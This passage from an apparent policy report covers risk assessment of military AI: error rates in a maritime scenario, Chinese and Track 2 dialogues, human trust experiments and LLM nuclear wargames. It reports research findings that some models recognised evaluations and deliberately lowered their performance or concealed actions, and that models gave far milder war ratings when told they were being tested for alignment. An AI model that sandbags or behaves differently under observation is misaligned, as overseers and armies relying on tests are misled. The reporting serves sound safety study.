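|---|---|---|---|
| A radio call and a closer look by camera | Delay | Low | Record alarms and train officers to expect many false ones |
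| An armed patrol boat intercepts the ship | Injuries, a diplomatic dispute, escalation | High | Check with a second kind of sensor, set a minimum review time, require a commander's approval and keep a line open to the neighbouring coast guard |
| The navy fires a missile at the ship | Civilian deaths, possibly war | Unacceptable at these error rates | Forbid this use unless separate evidence identifies the ship |

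Haste raises the number of uncaught false alarms from 2 to 8 a week, so a minimum review time is an obvious safeguard, but a commander who fears an attack may ignore it. A second sensor depends less on calm reviewers. Suppose a camera on a patrol aircraft wrongly confirms 5% of the civilian ships that the software has flagged. If its mistakes are independent of the software's, only 1 of the 20 weekly false alarms would reach an officer. Even hasty reviewers would then miss only 0.4 a week, or one every two and a half weeks.

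This safeguard also causes the navy to miss more hostile ships. If the camera recognises only 90% of them, the share missed rises from 5% to 14.5%. Commanders have to judge whether fewer wrongful interceptions are worth more missed threats. The safeguard may also prevent fewer wrongful interceptions than expected, because fog could mislead the camera and the software at the same time.

Some safeguards require specific software features. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* lists several from a US proposal, including ways for operators to intervene or stop the system, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. Without such records, the navy in the strait could count the software's mistakes but could not easily find out why they happened.

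### Testing, monitoring and reassessing

Under the Pentagon's directive, autonomous weapons must go through "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" and realistic testing. Verification checks whether engineers built the system to its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that the controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators", and that commanders must have training and doctrine that explain the system's limits. In the strait example, tests should therefore include the officers and put them under time pressure, because otherwise the 60% remains a guess.

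Testing may measure the software's false alarm rate better than its detection rate. The navy can run the software on recordings of thousands of civilian ships and measure the 2% false alarm rate quite well. But it may have only 20 recordings of hostile ships. If the software detects 19 of them, its measured detection rate is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to almost 100%. The navy could stage more attacks with its own boats, though a real enemy might behave differently.

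Once the system is in service, the navy should compare its actual alarms with the estimates. If the software flags 60 ships in a week instead of 22, something has changed, perhaps the traffic, a sensor or the software. The navy should decide before deployment how large a difference will require a new assessment, because officers who already depend on the system will be reluctant to switch it off.

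The Pentagon also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of this review "in cases of urgent military need", as Breaking Defense reported in 2023. In June 2026, Trump's memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Pete Hegseth a week later to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding or shortens testing (Gallego (2026)).

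Annual review is a sensible response to technology that changes quickly. But it may not make the weapons safer, because the officials could use each review to remove tests as well as add them.

### How this differs from a legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires parties to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. The CCW's guiding principles repeat this duty for new weapons. China, Russia and the United Kingdom are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews the legality of its weapons as a matter of policy.

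Unlike a legal review, which determines whether a state may use a weapon, a risk assessment identifies what could go wrong if it does. The navy's lawyers might not review the strait software, because states differ on whether software that only advises an officer counts as a means of warfare. If they did, the software would probably pass, because they could reasonably find that an officer is able to check each alarm and comply with the law. They would not have to consider that four in five of the ships confirmed in haste are civilian, unless they asked how the navy would use the system in a crisis.

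Legal reviews and risk assessments also differ on escalation. A lawful interception can still convince a neighbour that an attack has begun. Article 36 does not require reviewers to consider that, but a risk assessor would list it among the possible harms. Legal reviewers can also reject a weapon that works exactly as designed, for example because it causes unnecessary suffering, while risk assessors might rate the same weapon as very reliable.

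The two procedures still need some of the same evidence. To judge whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians, lawyers need to know its error rates and the test conditions. If engineers later retrain the software, both the legal conclusion and the risk estimate may be out of date. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 connects law and approval more closely. It amends an earlier provision to cover legal reviews when the Pentagon approves and deploys lethal autonomous weapons, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

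### China's paper of April 2025

In its 2021 position paper, China recommended managing military AI by tiers. It returned to the subject in April 2025, after the UN General Assembly had asked states for their views on military AI. The English text of *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security by the Application* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) proposes "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", together with "tiered and categorized management". This could mean that, much as in the procedure above, assessors would set a tier that determines how thoroughly they test.

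The Chinese text, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, differs slightly from the English. It calls for a "risk assessment and testing system" but does not say the system should be based on risk levels. It mentions levels only in the next phrase, which is about management. Elsewhere, the English has "forward-looking risk assessment" where the Chinese has *fengxian yanpan*, which means studying and judging risks and need not involve a formal procedure. The passage on testing uses *fengxian pinggu*, the usual term for a formal assessment.

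These differences may come from a translator trying to write readable English, so they are not evidence of a hidden policy. But they could cause trouble in a negotiation. A US delegate with the English text might expect China to link its tests to agreed tiers, and a Chinese delegate could correctly reply that the Chinese text contains no such commitment.

Neither version lists any tiers, explains how to estimate a risk or names anyone who would check the result. China wants each country to build its own legal and regulatory system according to "national conditions". The paper also recommends dialogue and policy coordination, but it does not recommend that armies show each other their assessments, so a government could adopt the whole proposal without revealing anything to a rival.

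### Risk tiers in Dubai

The unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University discussed the method in more detail at its 13th round, in Dubai on 15 and 16 November 2025. More than 30 people took part, and they focused on a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The experts discussed how to manage risks in specific cases and compared what each side means by "loss of control". They also discussed AI and nuclear weapons, building on the presidents' statement in Lima.

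The participants held two scenario exercises, one on the threat that non-state actors pose to national security and the other on inconsistent behaviour by AI systems. The second topic is relevant to testing because, if a system gives different answers in similar situations, a few good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave next time. The assessors then need many more runs to estimate a failure rate.

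The Tsinghua centre's account does not list the tiers or report that the two sides agreed on any. Agreement would have been difficult, because experts can accept the same method and still place the same system in different tiers. In the strait, a US expert might rate the interception of a foreign fishing boat as a moderate harm, while a Chinese expert might rate it as serious because the boat is in waters China claims. Better data on the software would not resolve this disagreement, because it would be about the sea rather than AI.

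### The China–Europe dialogues

The Tsinghua centre and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, held four dialogues between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. The participants came from think tanks, international organisations, technology companies and universities. They first sorted risks into categories, then examined scenarios and discussed confidence-building measures. The risks they identified were technical weaknesses, human error, misreading or malfunction in real operations, and damage to strategic stability.

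Besides the maritime case, the experts studied the use of AI-enabled weapons in a land conflict. They concentrated on whether the system's designers, its operators or those who oversaw the decision are accountable when such a weapon causes unintended harm. They also distinguished between design standards and operating policies as ways to reduce the risk. For example, engineers can make a weapon stop when it loses contact with its operator, but only a commander can forbid its use near a village. An assessment that lists "human control" as a safeguard without assigning it to anyone leaves open who is accountable.

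The experts wanted states to introduce confidence-building measures in phases, starting with core technical risks, such as bias and reliability, and trying to understand each other's technical approaches. States would also exchange information on technical vulnerabilities and major security risks so that they could respond to incidents in time. Starting with engineering is easier because neither side has to discuss its war plans. But a navy would hesitate to tell a rival about a vulnerability in its software before repairing it, so this exchange would probably work best for weaknesses in widely used civilian components.

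The summary also recommends slowing down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages so that people have time to judge and intervene. In the strait example, this could restore the reviewers' performance from 60% to 90% and prevent six wrongful confirmations a week. The experts acknowledged that urgent situations may not leave enough time. The delay would put a navy under real attack at a disadvantage, so each side would want some assurance that the other had slowed down too.

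All of these talks were Track 2, and they were far enough from government that the experts proposed inviting representatives of defence and foreign policy institutions as observers, to make the results more useful for policy. In February 2026 the Tsinghua centre met both its American and its European partners in Munich, where misuse of AI by non-state actors was one of the main topics.

### Does China's civilian framework cover military AI?

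On 14 September 2026, two days before Dong Jun's speech at the Xiangshan Forum, the Chinese standards committee TC260 released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a detailed document on AI risks and the third version in three years. The second version, from 2025, introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The Carnegie Endowment called that version a comprehensive account of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks.

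Version 3.0 grades a risk by the scenario in which people use the AI, the system's intelligence and the scale of its use. These criteria give a mixed result for the strait, where the scenario is dangerous but the software only advises and perhaps a dozen officers use it. Scale makes sense as a criterion for a chatbot with millions of users, but it could be misleading for military systems, because a single mistake by a program with very few users might start a war.

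The framework appears to be a civilian document. The committee, which sets cybersecurity standards, drafted it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of China's internet regulator. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names no military body among those involved. The framework's principles assign duties to developers, service providers and users of AI, and do not mention armed forces. Chinese law also tends to separate civilian and military matters. For example, the Data Security Law of 2021 leaves the protection of military data to rules from the Central Military Commission.

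Even civilian companies do not have to follow the framework. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, described it on state television as guidance that regulators can use as a yardstick (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). According to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), assessment combines companies' own checks with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Neither account suggests that a civilian regulator could inspect a People's Liberation Army laboratory.

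Many of the listed risks would still concern an army, including corrupted training data, interference with sensors and failures that spread through groups of uncrewed machines. A company that sells software to both hospitals and the navy might follow the same procedure for both. China could also offer the categories to other governments as a starting point, since they are public in Chinese and English. When a journalist asked on 15 September how China assesses AI risks, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun cited the new framework (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)). But his answer does not show that China's armed forces use the framework, and foreign governments should not treat it as a description of how those forces test weapons.

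### What rivals could exchange

A completed risk assessment is useful to an enemy. If the navy disclosed that its software misses one hostile ship in 20, a rival would try to find out what the missed ships have in common. If it disclosed that false alarms double in fog, the rival would know when the navy's reviewers are busiest. Details about training data, sensor ranges and the time officers take to review an alarm could also help a rival. IAPS, a US think tank, calls the accidental release of such information "unintended capabilities disclosure". It suggests topics for Track 2 talks that are unlikely to cause it, including lessons from carrying out risk assessments before deployment.

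States may keep even their risk assessment procedures secret. Britain published five ethical principles for defence AI in 2022 and more detailed rules in 2024, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The first part of those rules, the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Pt 1* (2024), is public. But the second part, which contains the risk assessment toolkit, is not available to the public, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *JSP 936*. Since Britain withholds the toolkit from its own citizens, it is unlikely to share it with Russia or China.

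Rivals could still exchange four kinds of information fairly safely. The least sensitive is a list of risk categories. A Tsinghua CISS article suggests using the three in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on advanced AI: misuse, malfunction and systemic risks. These were not designed for military use, and rivals would have to list escalation between states under one of them or add it as a fourth.

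Definitions are also relatively safe to share. The Brookings–Tsinghua experts published a shared glossary in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow, told China Daily that comparing definitions helped them "map out where our risk perceptions actually diverge". The two navies in the strait would need a shared definition of a false alarm. One might count every civilian ship that the software flags, and the other only those that officers confirm. The first would then report 20 false alarms and the second 2, even with identical systems.

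Test methods are more sensitive. A navy could explain that it tests officers under time pressure and repeats its tests after each software update, without giving the results. But if it handed over the full test plan, a rival might notice that no test includes ships with false identification signals, and start using such signals. General descriptions are safer to exchange than detailed plans, but they provide less reassurance.

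The fourth kind is a threshold for reporting incidents. The two navies might agree to contact each other whenever AI-assisted misidentification leads one of them to fire at, board or chase the other's vessel. The other side already knows about such an event, so reporting it reveals little beyond the cause. The navies would learn more from near misses that only one of them noticed, but that navy would usually withhold them. Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings with a narrow scope in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, drawing on the experience of the 1998 maritime agreement.

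Rivals could also compare how they assess a fictional system. A Tsinghua scholar cited in the newsletter aisafetychina proposed "joint or parallel scenario exercises" on AI risks, along with exchanges on evaluation and terminology. In a parallel exercise, two teams might separately assess the same imaginary strait, with the same ships and error rates. If one team rated an interception as high risk and the other rated it as low, they would discover a disagreement without discussing any real equipment. This could prevent some misunderstandings about what each side considers dangerous, though it would not show whether either navy follows its method in its own assessments.

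### Problems that better procedures do not solve

The most important probabilities in a military assessment are often unknown. The figure of 2 hostile ships in 1,000 in the strait example was an assumption. If the rate were 20 in 1,000, about half of the software's alarms would be real, and if it were 1 in 5,000, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be. The navy cannot know the true rate in a crisis, when its rival may be hiding ships among civilian traffic. It has even less basis for estimating the chance that a wrongful interception leads to war, because there have been so few comparable events.

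The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) discusses the same difficulty in civilian AI. It recommends numerical estimates where modelling is possible, as in nuclear safety and aviation, and working systematically through scenarios and clearly stating the level of risk where the uncertainty is unacceptably large. This is better than inventing a precise probability, but it makes comparison between rivals harder. Two armies that both rate a risk "high" may have very different dangers in mind, and an army that wants to deploy a system has an incentive to rate its risk "moderate".

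Systems and their surroundings also change after testing. Engineers retrain the software, a supplier updates a component, or fishermen buy new boats that the software has not encountered. An enemy will look for weaknesses and change its behaviour to exploit them. A strict rule would require new tests after every update, but in wartime an army may need to update its software within days to counter enemy jamming. It then has to choose between using the updated system without new tests and keeping one that the enemy has learned to defeat. Testing only the parts that an update affects would save time, but in a large neural network engineers often cannot tell which behaviours a small change will alter.

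Tests are also less reliable for some advanced models. Framework 3.0 cites reports of models that recognised an evaluation and deliberately lowered their performance or concealed what they had done. Simple ship-recognition software is unlikely to do this, but a general-purpose model that advises a commander may behave differently in a test than in a real crisis.

The interaction between two rivals' systems is the hardest problem to assess. Suppose that after several wrongful interceptions, the neighbouring state sends escorts with its fishing fleet. The escorted boats look more like a naval formation, so the software's false-alarm rate doubles to 4%, or 40 false alarms a week. Hasty reviewers fail to catch 16 of them. These lead to more interceptions, and the neighbour responds with more escorts. The neighbour's own warning software counts the approaching patrol boats and reports a growing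 threat.

Each navy may have tested its own software honestly and found it acceptable, but neither could have tested how the two systems would interact, because it did not have the other's software and did not know how the other's officers would respond. A joint test would require both to reveal the systems they most want to protect. Each can simulate the other, but the results will depend on its own assumptions about the rival, which may be wrong in the same way as those built into its software. The navies could instead agree never to send an armed boat on an AI alarm alone, which would interrupt the cycle even if neither understood the other's system.

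## What experiments show about people and AI models in simulated crises

An army assessing its AI needs to know how officers will respond to the AI's advice under pressure and, if the AI is a language model, what it will advise. Real crises provide little data on either question, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. Some test whether people follow advice that may be wrong. Others have language models play national leaders against each other and count how often they escalate. The games between models have produced more alarming headlines, but they are further from how armies use AI.

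### People who receive advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on automation bias with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether each plane was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then saw a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

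Participants changed their answers after 23% of the suggestions. When the suggestion came from an AI, the rate was about 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. If so, a short introductory course might make soldiers more trusting without improving their judgment. Participants switched about three percentage points more often in harder rounds, which hid more of the aircraft and allowed less time.

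However, changing an answer is not always a mistake, because many of the suggestions were right. The participants also had good reason to take advice, because they were poor at telling the aircraft apart. In practice rounds without time pressure, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely better than chance. They were civilians with nothing at stake.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the civilians followed wrong advice in 9% of trials. The cadets were less than half as likely to do so, according to Defense One (2026). The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice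 as extensively tested, while this description hardly affected the civilians.

The cadets' training may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but their skill at recognising aircraft may also explain it. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, and the earlier survey had found that people who did well in practice switched less. The civilians had also taken the test three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used chatbots. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that training helps, but it does not show which part of a cadet's education is responsible.

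By contrast, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, found that Israeli military personnel tended to distrust an AI's targeting recommendations, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. The study used a close replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. Its two experiments involved 2,015 people, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Adding explanations reduced the aversion and led participants to consider the recommendations more carefully.

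A reader of the Schneier blog asked whether the participants were more careful because researchers were watching. The reader cited reports that Israeli operators in Gaza took as little as 20 seconds to approve targets from Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected militants. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such quick approvals were probably wrong. Still, a participant in an experiment doesn't have hundreds of other targets waiting, so the study may understate how readily a tired officer would approve one.

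Trusting a machine too little can also cause deaths. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. An assessment that tests only for automation bias would miss such a failure. The results from West Point and Israel suggest that people's errors depend on the task, their skill and the stakes, so an army would have to test its own crews for both too much trust and too little.

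### Language models as national leaders

The early experiments with language models used systems that developers have since replaced several times. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) had models, including early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, choose actions for countries from a fixed list. The models tended to escalate and sometimes used nuclear weapons (Axios, *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

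*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts who played a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models matched the human teams on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest they differed systematically, in ways that varied between models. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had them write a discussion among the players or simply state what a team would do. In the written discussions, the imaginary players hardly responded to one another, and giving them different backgrounds produced no realistic differences.

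In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers through 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

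At least one side used a battlefield nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of a large-scale strike on the enemy's homeland. Claude used battlefield nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Nuclear threats usually failed, as the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of the nuclear-level actions.

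GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It used a battlefield nuclear weapon 17% of the time and lost every game without a deadline, but used one every time and won 75% of games with a deadline. Testing it only in open-ended crises would have made it look more restrained than it was.

The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that gave nuclear-level actions a 5–15% chance of an accident. In one case, it had ordered several battlefield strikes, "strictly limited to military targets", and the rule turned them into an attack on cities. The post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* questions how Payne designed and interpreted this rule. Accidents under the rule could only make an action more extreme, so the game could not produce a failed launch or an order that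 went unanswered. But the rule does represent a real problem, because only the side that had the accident knew it was one. The models sometimes used this to their advantage. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its rival might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably.

### How rules and wording change the results

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to how much more extreme it was, and a side with a large enough lead won outright. The most serious nuclear threats gained much less territory until one side had used a battlefield nuclear weapon, so a player that wanted its threats to be more effective had a reason to use one. The models did not see the numbers behind the options, but they could see how territory changed after each turn.

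Some of the scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the model read that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate", and in another that defeat would mean the end of its government. Both had deadlines, and Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the rest of the scenario. Time pressure probably did matter, because GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in the deadline games over mineral deposits, where national survival was not at stake, although the winner-takes-all rules of those games may also have contributed.

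Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, got a very different result from a different game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players lead two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players set their own goals and wrote their own moves, and they avoided war, even after one side received extra battlefield nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson gave that side an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game escalated to nuclear use.

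League and Dawson made only a few runs of each version and do not claim to have settled the matter. Their game had different goals from Payne's and let players write their own moves, and either difference could explain the restraint in the first two versions. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer another explanation. Much of the published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and governments' public statements exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Models are trained on these texts and on far less writing about accepting defeat or ending a war. Both explanations could be right, since a model may have learned the logic of escalation in training and apply it mainly when there is something to win in the game.

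Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models with a single decision in which launching was always the winning move. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country against one that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians and said that the nuclear-armed country's leaders expected to win. Touchent presented the decision as an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons. The table shows how often four of the models chose to launch. Each figure is based on 30 runs.

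| Model | Losing (English prompt) | Level (English prompt) | Winning (English prompt) | Winning (Japanese prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The last two columns are the most informative, because a country that is already winning does not need to launch. GPT-5.2 launched almost every time, while Claude Opus never did. The launch rates of Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro depended heavily on the language of the prompt. With an English prompt, an instruction to write out all its analysis in English raised Sonnet's launch rate in the winning position from 40% to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese resulted in a rate of 37%. Touchent suggests that the emphasis on victims in Japanese writing about nuclear weapons may explain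 the effect, but could not inspect the training data to check.

Models may also respond to being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Chupilkin varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military casualties, and economic cost, and collected 12,800 ratings. The average was 20.7. When Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that they were "tested for alignment with human values", the average fell to 7.3, and every model's average declined.

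The sentence also changed what most affected the ratings. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models without it, while civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 when it was included. An army that openly tests a model's values could therefore approve one that later gives its staff more aggressive advice. Chupilkin stresses that the low ratings do not show that the models are safe either, because the questions were abstract and lacked operational detail.

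### From games to real command

Critics have good reason not to treat these results as forecasts of war. No government is known to have given a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons, and the US and Chinese presidents affirmed in Lima in 2024 that humans should control that decision. Payne writes that nobody proposes giving language models this control. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide information about models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They think wargames are for studying human judgement.

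A high rate of escalation among models also means little without a human comparison in the same game. People escalate in wargames too. Lawyers, Guns & Money, a blog, describes a study of a US–China war in which 3 of 15 games ended in general nuclear war. All-out nuclear war was no more common in Payne's 21 games. This does not show that people are more dangerous than models, because the designers of the US–China game wanted to find out what makes nuclear use more likely. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, another wargame study, found that overconfidence in cyberattacks encouraged players to attack an enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

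In at least one comparison, the people were more aggressive than the AI. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University in Virginia, describes a simulated crisis in the Taiwan Strait in December 2023. The human team tried to shape and coerce China's behaviour, at times aggressively, while the AI's recommendations were more reactive and defensive. A single exercise with an early model cannot outweigh the later results, but it shows that AI does not always give more warlike advice than people.

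The most convincing reply to the critics is that a model can affect a war without commanding anything. AI decision-support systems already influence lethal decisions, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*. In the war with Iran, the US military reportedly used its Maven system to get targeting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, according to Kahn and colleagues. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that developers are also building language-model tools to help senior officials with scenario planning. Officers may also train against models. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 test in which NATO defence attachés played an Arctic crisis against an AI adversary to see how credibly it could imitate a state. If such an adversary escalates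 too readily, officers may learn to expect the same of a real rival.

The aircraft experiments show that advice changes people's decisions. Rivera and colleagues warned that busy officials might come to carry out a model's proposals with little thought, which would leave the model effectively in charge. But an officer who accepts a hint about the shape of a wing may still reject a recommendation to fire a missile, and the Israeli results suggest that people become more sceptical as the stakes rise. None of the experiments described here measured how much a current language model's advice changes officers' decisions in a timed crisis. The games therefore show what some models may recommend, but not how much more likely a war becomes when staff use them.

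### What a state could conclude, and test with a rival

The experiments are more useful as a guide to what to test than as a source for risk assessments, where a state should not use the 95% from Payne's games, or any similar figure, as the probability of escalation. An army that wants a model to advise its staff should test the exact version it will use, with the same instructions and in the same language. It should compare the model's answers with and without a deadline, with goals such as "win" and "avoid war", and with prompts that do and don't reveal that the crisis is a test. If a small change of wording turns a cautious recommendation into a recommendation to attack, that is an important finding even if the army can't tell which answer is typical. The army should then give the advice to its own officers, some of it deliberately wrong, and measure how often they follow it.

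Two rival states could begin with an experiment that League and Dawson propose. It would use one model in one scenario and vary only whether the game sets the players' goals and whether the players choose from a menu. A few hundred runs would be enough. Both governments could use the same downloadable model, so neither would reveal its own software. They could also repeat the game in English and Chinese to see whether their staffs would get different advice. The experiment would cost little, but the governments would learn more about the model than about each other.

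An experiment with officers from both countries would be more informative. They could lead opposing forces in a fictional crisis, with advice the organisers had written beforehand. The organisers would vary whether the advice was right and how long the officers had to decide. In some rounds they would also make one side's move more extreme than its officers had ordered, as in Payne's games. Half of the pairs would have a communication line they could use to explain the accident. The two governments could then see whether officers use the line honestly, whether the other side believes them, and whether a deadline makes either less likely.

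The experiment would need more people than a typical expert dialogue. Suppose haste raises the share of decisions in which officers follow wrong advice from 4% to 9%. For an 80% chance of detecting this increase by the usual statistical standard, the organisers would need about 380 decisions made with enough time and 380 made in haste. At ten decisions each, this would require at least 76 officers, and probably more, because the same person's decisions tend to be similar.

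Armies would hesitate to show a rival how quickly their officers decide or what provokes them to shoot. They could send cadets instead and share only how much the hotline or the deadline changed the results, not each country's separate results. Cadets may not decide as commanders would, and players who know a rival is watching may behave better than they would in a real crisis. If they still mistook accidents for attacks when they had a hotline, both governments would have reason to doubt that a hotline alone would protect them.

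## 2025 and 2026: votes at the United Nations, the A Coruña summit and the Geneva review conference

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and a single government cannot block a decision there as it can under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Resolutions often pass over the objections of the largest military powers, but they are only recommendations. The Assembly can ask for reports, convene talks and urge states to negotiate, but it cannot make a state give up a weapon.

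### Two subjects, six resolutions

The Assembly treats autonomous weapons and military AI as separate subjects. A drone that picks its own target comes under the resolutions on autonomous weapons, which began in 2023. Software that ranks targets for a commander comes only under the resolutions on military AI, which began in 2024 and in which the Assembly has asked for much less. In 2025 the Assembly added a resolution on AI in the command of nuclear weapons. The table lists the votes for, against and abstaining, in that order.

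| Resolution | What it did | Vote | Notable positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 78/241 (December 2023) | Asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views | 152–4–11 | US in favour; China abstained; Russia and India against |
| Autonomous weapons, 79/62 (December 2024) | Arranged talks in New York in 2025, open to all states | 166–3–15 | US in favour; Russia against |
| Military AI, 79/239 (December 2024) | Asked the Secretary-General to collect views and report on them | 159–2–5 | US and China in favour; Russia against |
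| Autonomous weapons, 80/57 (December 2025) | Urged the CCW's parties to finish the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations" | 164–6–7 | US and Russia against; China abstained |
| Military AI, 80/58 (December 2025) | Arranged informal exchanges in Geneva | 167–5–5 | US and Russia against |
| AI in nuclear command (December 2025) | Demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications | 118–9–44 | US, Russia, France and UK against |

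The most important change is in the vote of the United States, which supported the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but opposed all three in 2025, alongside Russia, North Korea and Israel, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. India opposed the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons but neither opposed the 2025 one nor abstained on it.

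Attendance affects the totals in the table, so the rise after 2023 may not mean that support for action on autonomous weapons grew. All states also vote a few weeks earlier in the First Committee, which handles disarmament. In 2023, 164 states voted in favour there, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). In 2024 the number was 161, but five more states, including Botswana and Grenada, voted yes in the full Assembly, according to the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The committee's total fell to 156 in 2025 and rose to 163 in autumn 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

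Support has therefore stayed roughly constant. This is still some progress, because the 2025 resolution mentioned future negotiations, while the 2023 one mainly requested a report. But voting for the 2025 resolution did not commit a government to a treaty, or even to a position on what a treaty should prohibit.

The resolution on nuclear command was much more divisive. It demanded human control over entire command, control and communications systems, whereas the US and Chinese presidents had spoken in Lima only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States voted against it. Their votes are weak evidence that they want to automate launches, because in 2022 all three had promised to keep humans in control of actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. They may have objected to other states setting requirements for their nuclear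 systems, or to the resolution's reference to the "total elimination" of nuclear weapons.

### Exchanges in New York and Geneva

The Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI drew on submissions from governments and other organisations, including China's paper from that April. Such a report presents proposals side by side, but governments do not have to answer each other's questions about them. The Assembly next brought the delegations together.

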